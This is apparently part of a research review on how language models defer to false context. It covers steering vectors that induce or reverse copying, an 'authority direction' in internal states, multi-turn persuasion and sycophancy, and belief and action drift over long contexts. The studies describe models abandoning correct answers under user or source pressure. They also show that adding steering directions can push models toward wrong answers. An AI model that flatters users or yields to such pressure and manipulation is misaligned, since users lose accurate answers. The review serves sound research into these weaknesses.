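### Starting and stopping copying

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, compared how hard it is to push a model each way. They placed a false answer in two kinds of sentence. For a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (it is in Antarctica), one sentence stated that the ridge is in the Americas, and the other mentioned the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. They averaged the model's internal states over thousands of sentences of each kind, and subtracted the average for relevant sentences from the average for irrelevant ones. The result is a vector *v*, which they added to the internal state *h*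 at chosen tokens:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α makes the false answer look irrelevant and should restore recall. A negative α makes it look relevant and should start copying.

| | Restoring recall | Starting copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength that worked best | α = +30 | α = −3 |
| Tokens where it worked | Only the false answer in the passage | The false answer, the subject or the last token |
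| Cost in fluency | Sharp | Small |
| Highest success on PopQA, Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
| Highest success on PopQA, OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 15% |

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. This is true of the strength needed, the choice of tokens and the loss of fluency, but inducing recall succeeded more often. The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the recall test began with an authoritative false statement and the copying test began with a vague mention of the false answer.

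A failed intervention doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because it may have been applied at the wrong position. When the researchers added the vector at the false answer in Gemma2-2B, later layers attended less to that answer and more to the subject of the question, and the stored answer overtook the false one. When they added it at the subject or the last token, the model copied the false answer less but did not recall the stored answer instead.

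All three models in the study are small, with 1 or 2 billion parameters. The prompt told them to copy the answer from the context if it was there, so a model that copied may have been only reporting the passage. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have affected the boundary they measured.

### Removing the authority direction

Kumar and Chopra looked for a similar vector behind their models' deference to a "verified source". They averaged a model's internal states over three sets of prompts: with no note (μ_N), with a note endorsing the correct answer (μ_C), and with a note endorsing the wrong one (μ_W). The authority direction is the combined shift that the two notes produce, scaled to length 1:

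v = [(μ_C − μ_N) + (μ_W − μ_N)] / ‖(μ_C − μ_N) + (μ_W − μ_N)‖

To remove it, they subtract the part of the internal state that lies along *v*:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

If a state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and *v* were (1, 0), full removal with α = 1 would give (0, 4), and half removal would give (1.5, 4). Real states have thousands of numbers, but the operation is the same. The table shows how often each model agreed with a wrong source before and after removal.

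| Model | Trivia, before | Trivia, after | PIQA, before | PIQA, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.7% | 5.2% | 57.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59.9% | 44.0% | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 83.4% | 64.0% | 96.2% | 78.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | 53.3% | 89.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 58.7% | 55.8% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

Removing the direction almost eliminated the effect in Qwen3.5, reduced it in GPT-OSS and the two OLMo models, and hardly changed it in Gemma-4. The direction came from trivia prompts alone, so the PIQA results show that it isn't specific to trivia.

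Adding the authority direction to prompts without a note, where no source is mentioned, had the reverse effect. It turned 58.8% of correct answers wrong in OLMo-3.1, 32.7% in GPT-OSS, 19.0% in OLMo-2 and 16.1% in Qwen3.5. A direction fitted after shuffling the labels changed almost none.

In Gemma-4, the largest effect of adding the direction was 10.6%, and it fell to 1.7% when the researchers repeated the run. The part of the model's internal state along this direction does grow as the note's wording becomes more authoritative. A direction fitted only to notes endorsing correct answers was almost identical to one fitted only to notes endorsing wrong ones. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the direction reflects the presence of an endorsement but doesn't control whether the model follows it. Researchers can therefore read information from a model's internal states that has little influence on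 its answer. Similarly, some models in the binder scenarios named the better observer and then ignored that observer's record.

### Sources and users inside the model

Kumar and Chopra also fitted one direction to notes from a source and another to claims from a user, where the notes and claims endorsed the same wrong answer. The two directions are nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 in Qwen3.5, 0.995 in GPT-OSS and 0.90 in OLMo-3.1 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). But removing one had a different effect from removing the other, given here as the change in agreement with the wrong answer in percentage points.

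| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with source | Agreement with user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona lowered agreement with the source by 70 points, about as much as removing the source direction did. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from that model.

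The GPT-OSS result is surprising because the user and source directions have a cosine of 0.995. Removing the user direction leaves only a tenth of any shift along the source direction, yet it lowered agreement with the source by only 9 points. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the two directions share a large component that represents an endorsement, and that the small difference between them represents who made it. They present this as an interpretation and say their experiments don't isolate it.

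The removal formula suggests another contributing factor. Full removal sets the component along the direction to zero, which may not be its value in a prompt without a note. It may therefore also delete parts of the state unrelated to the endorsement. If the state is much larger than the shift a note causes, removing two nearly identical directions can delete noticeably different parts of the state.

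The attribution patch avoids this problem by adding a fixed amount of the difference between the two speakers. Let *s* be the average shift that a source's endorsement produces in the internal states, and *u* the average shift from a user's. The patch first finds what they share, then removes that part from their difference:

m = (s + u) / 2

d = (s − u) − the part of (s − u) that lies along m

The researchers scale *d* to length 1 and add a fixed multiple of it at every token of the endorsement, leaving the text of the prompt unchanged. A negative multiple moves a source's endorsement towards the user's pattern, and a positive one does the reverse. The results below are for the pair of wordings that matched source and user most closely.

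| Model | Original gap between source and user | Source moved towards user | User moved towards source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.1 points | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 50.0 points | −30.5 | +32.0 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 34.0 points | −19.4 | +20.3 |

Moving the source towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap. The researchers had fixed the layer and strength before testing on 512 new questions. The effect also had the expected sign at five neighbouring layers, with three wordings, and with the endorsement before or after the question. This is stronger evidence than the removals provided that these models process the two kinds of endorsement differently. But the patch may change more than the speaker's identity, because the source is also a verified expert and the user is not.

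For comparison, Kumar and Chopra tried a standard method of steering models away from sycophancy. It lowered agreement with a wrong source by 3 to 17 points, and they cite this as a reason to fit a direction to the source itself. But the method lowered agreement with users by at most 2.8 points, so it barely reduced sycophancy. We still don't know how much a successful treatment for sycophancy would reduce deference to sources.

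### How much knowledge the interventions recover

Qwen3.5's fall from 42.7% to 5.2% suggests that stored knowledge returned, but this is uncertain because the prompt gave only two options. Anything that pushes a model away from the endorsed option leaves it with the correct one, even if it recalls nothing. A note endorsing the correct answer would provide a check. If Qwen3.5 rejected that answer after the removal, the intervention would have made it reject what the note endorses without restoring its knowledge. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that they did not test whether models still benefit from correct notes after removal. The answers that returned in Li, Chen and Tong's experiments are better evidence of recovery, because their models had to complete a sentence without a list of options.

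The choice of settings adds to the uncertainty. For most removals and additions, Kumar and Chopra reported the layer and strength with the largest effect among those they tried, and their confidence intervals don't account for this selection. In a check on separate halves of the questions, 46 of 48 measurements came within 3.5 points of their reference values, but some of those runs used different layers from the main results. After removal, for example, GPT-OSS agreed with the wrong source on 73.0% of PIQA questions in the main results and on 6.2% in the reference run for the check.

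An intervention that restores correct answers might also harm other abilities. The researchers tested each model on 300 general-knowledge and reasoning questions and 200 mathematics problems and detected no loss of accuracy, but with so few questions, losses of roughly 6 to 14 points remain possible. Qwen3.5 scored 4 points lower in mathematics after the removal, with an interval from a 13.6-point loss to a 5.7-point gain.

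Even a complete recovery would show only that the answer was not lost. It would not show whether the model had been relying on the passage or only reporting what it said. Tests on related tasks can distinguish the two. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive false description in the prompt also changed a model's code and cost estimates, so the model was doing more than reporting what the document said. However, it often gave up the claim when challenged.

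### Many turns of persuasion

If a model only reports a passage, its answer should depend on what the latest question asks for, but if it comes to rely on a claim, the change might grow as the conversation continues. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave six models up to four persuasive messages about yes-or-no questions on general facts, medicine and hate speech. After each message, they asked the question again and left this exchange out of the conversation so that the model's answer could not influence later turns.

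In Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest of the six models, 82.5% of changes in answer came at the first message, but this early collapse was not general across the models. Under the basic form of persuasion, Llama 3.2-3B kept an average of only 3.5% of its answers through all four messages, compared with 71.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen 2.5-7B kept 49.3%, more than the 32.5% kept by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

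The study also reports the average turn at which beliefs changed. This average must include answers that never changed, which the researchers coded as 6, because GPT-4o-mini averages 5.3 on the hate-speech questions and the last point at which a change could register is 5. A high average therefore doesn't show that a model changes its answers slowly, since it may rarely change them.

The choice of questions may also explain some of the early changes. The researchers kept questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence and gave the same set to every model. A small model could have answered many of them correctly but with low confidence. Selecting questions by each model's confidence would show whether beliefs held with high confidence also change at the first message.

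Huang and colleagues argue that their separate question captures actual shifts in belief. It guards against mistaking a polite reply for agreement, but it can't distinguish belief from compliance, because the persuasive messages were still in the prompt when the model answered. Another of their results suggests compliance in at least one model. On a later set of test questions, adding an instruction to maintain correct answers in the face of persuasion raised the share GPT-4o-mini kept from 60.1% to 95.0%. The instruction supplied no new facts, so the model must already have had what it needed to answer correctly. For Llama 3.2-3B, the same instruction raised the share only from 9.1% to 24.5%.

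Asking models to state their confidence with each answer lowered their average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Mistral 7B's resistance, however, rose considerably on the factual and medical questions.

Kumar and Chopra tested their authority direction under repeated pressure using SYCON, a set of dialogues in which a user keeps asserting a false premise. Among dialogues where the model at first rejected the premise, adding the direction at every turn raised the share in which it later gave in from 39% to 91% in GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% in Qwen3.5. The increases in the other three models were too small to distinguish from chance. The effect was also erratic, since adding the direction more weakly at the same layer of GPT-OSS lowered the share to about 25%.

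### Drift over long contexts

A model's answers can also shift when nobody is trying to persuade it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them debate or read at length, and then asked it again. The models debated moral dilemmas and whether to answer possibly unsafe requests. In the reading condition, they read political and historical works of up to 80,000 words and then answered 51 questions on policies such as gun control. In another condition, they researched the same topics on the web. The researchers also gave models tasks in which each choice of action implied a position.

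| Model | Debate: answers changed | Debate: actions changed | Reading: answers changed | Reading: actions changed | Research: answers changed | Research: actions changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
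| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

*The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026), a popular account by the paper's lead author, opens by saying that Grok 4 was "trained" on 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. In the experiment, the text was in the prompt and the model's parameters did not change, as the article later states. The distinction matters because the effects of training would carry over to every later conversation.

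Some answers would probably change if a model were asked the same question twice. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers after research and 13.5% after reading, which suggests that repeating the question accounts for little of the change after reading. There is no comparable check for the debates, where the questions were more evenly balanced and the researchers had chosen cases on which models often disagree.

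Models whose answers drift after reading a text don't seem to be copying an answer from it. Geng and colleagues took a smaller set of texts and questions and blanked out the 200 sentences most similar in meaning to each question. Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading conservative works with these sentences removed. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than particular statements in it. But books of this length have thousands of sentences, and the researchers note that similarity in meaning is an imperfect guide to which ones bear on a question. The questions also differ from the factual ones in the copying experiments, because a question about gun control has no single stored fact to recover.

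The changes in action suggest that more than the models' wording had shifted. During persuasion, GPT-5's and Claude 4 Sonnet's stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing over ten rounds. But answers and actions often changed by different amounts. In debate, Claude 4 Sonnet's actions changed more than its answers, while DeepSeek's actions changed less than its answers. A user who checks for drift only by asking the model for its opinion could therefore miss a change in its actions.

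Geng and colleagues asked their final questions immediately after the debate or reading, and Huang and colleagues stayed within a single conversation, so neither study measured how long a change lasts. Researchers could test this by continuing the conversation on unrelated subjects and then repeating the question. They could also delete the persuasive text but keep the model's replies. If the new answer persisted, the model would be drawing on what it had written itself, and an assistant that saves notes between sessions could retain the change long after the original text was gone.
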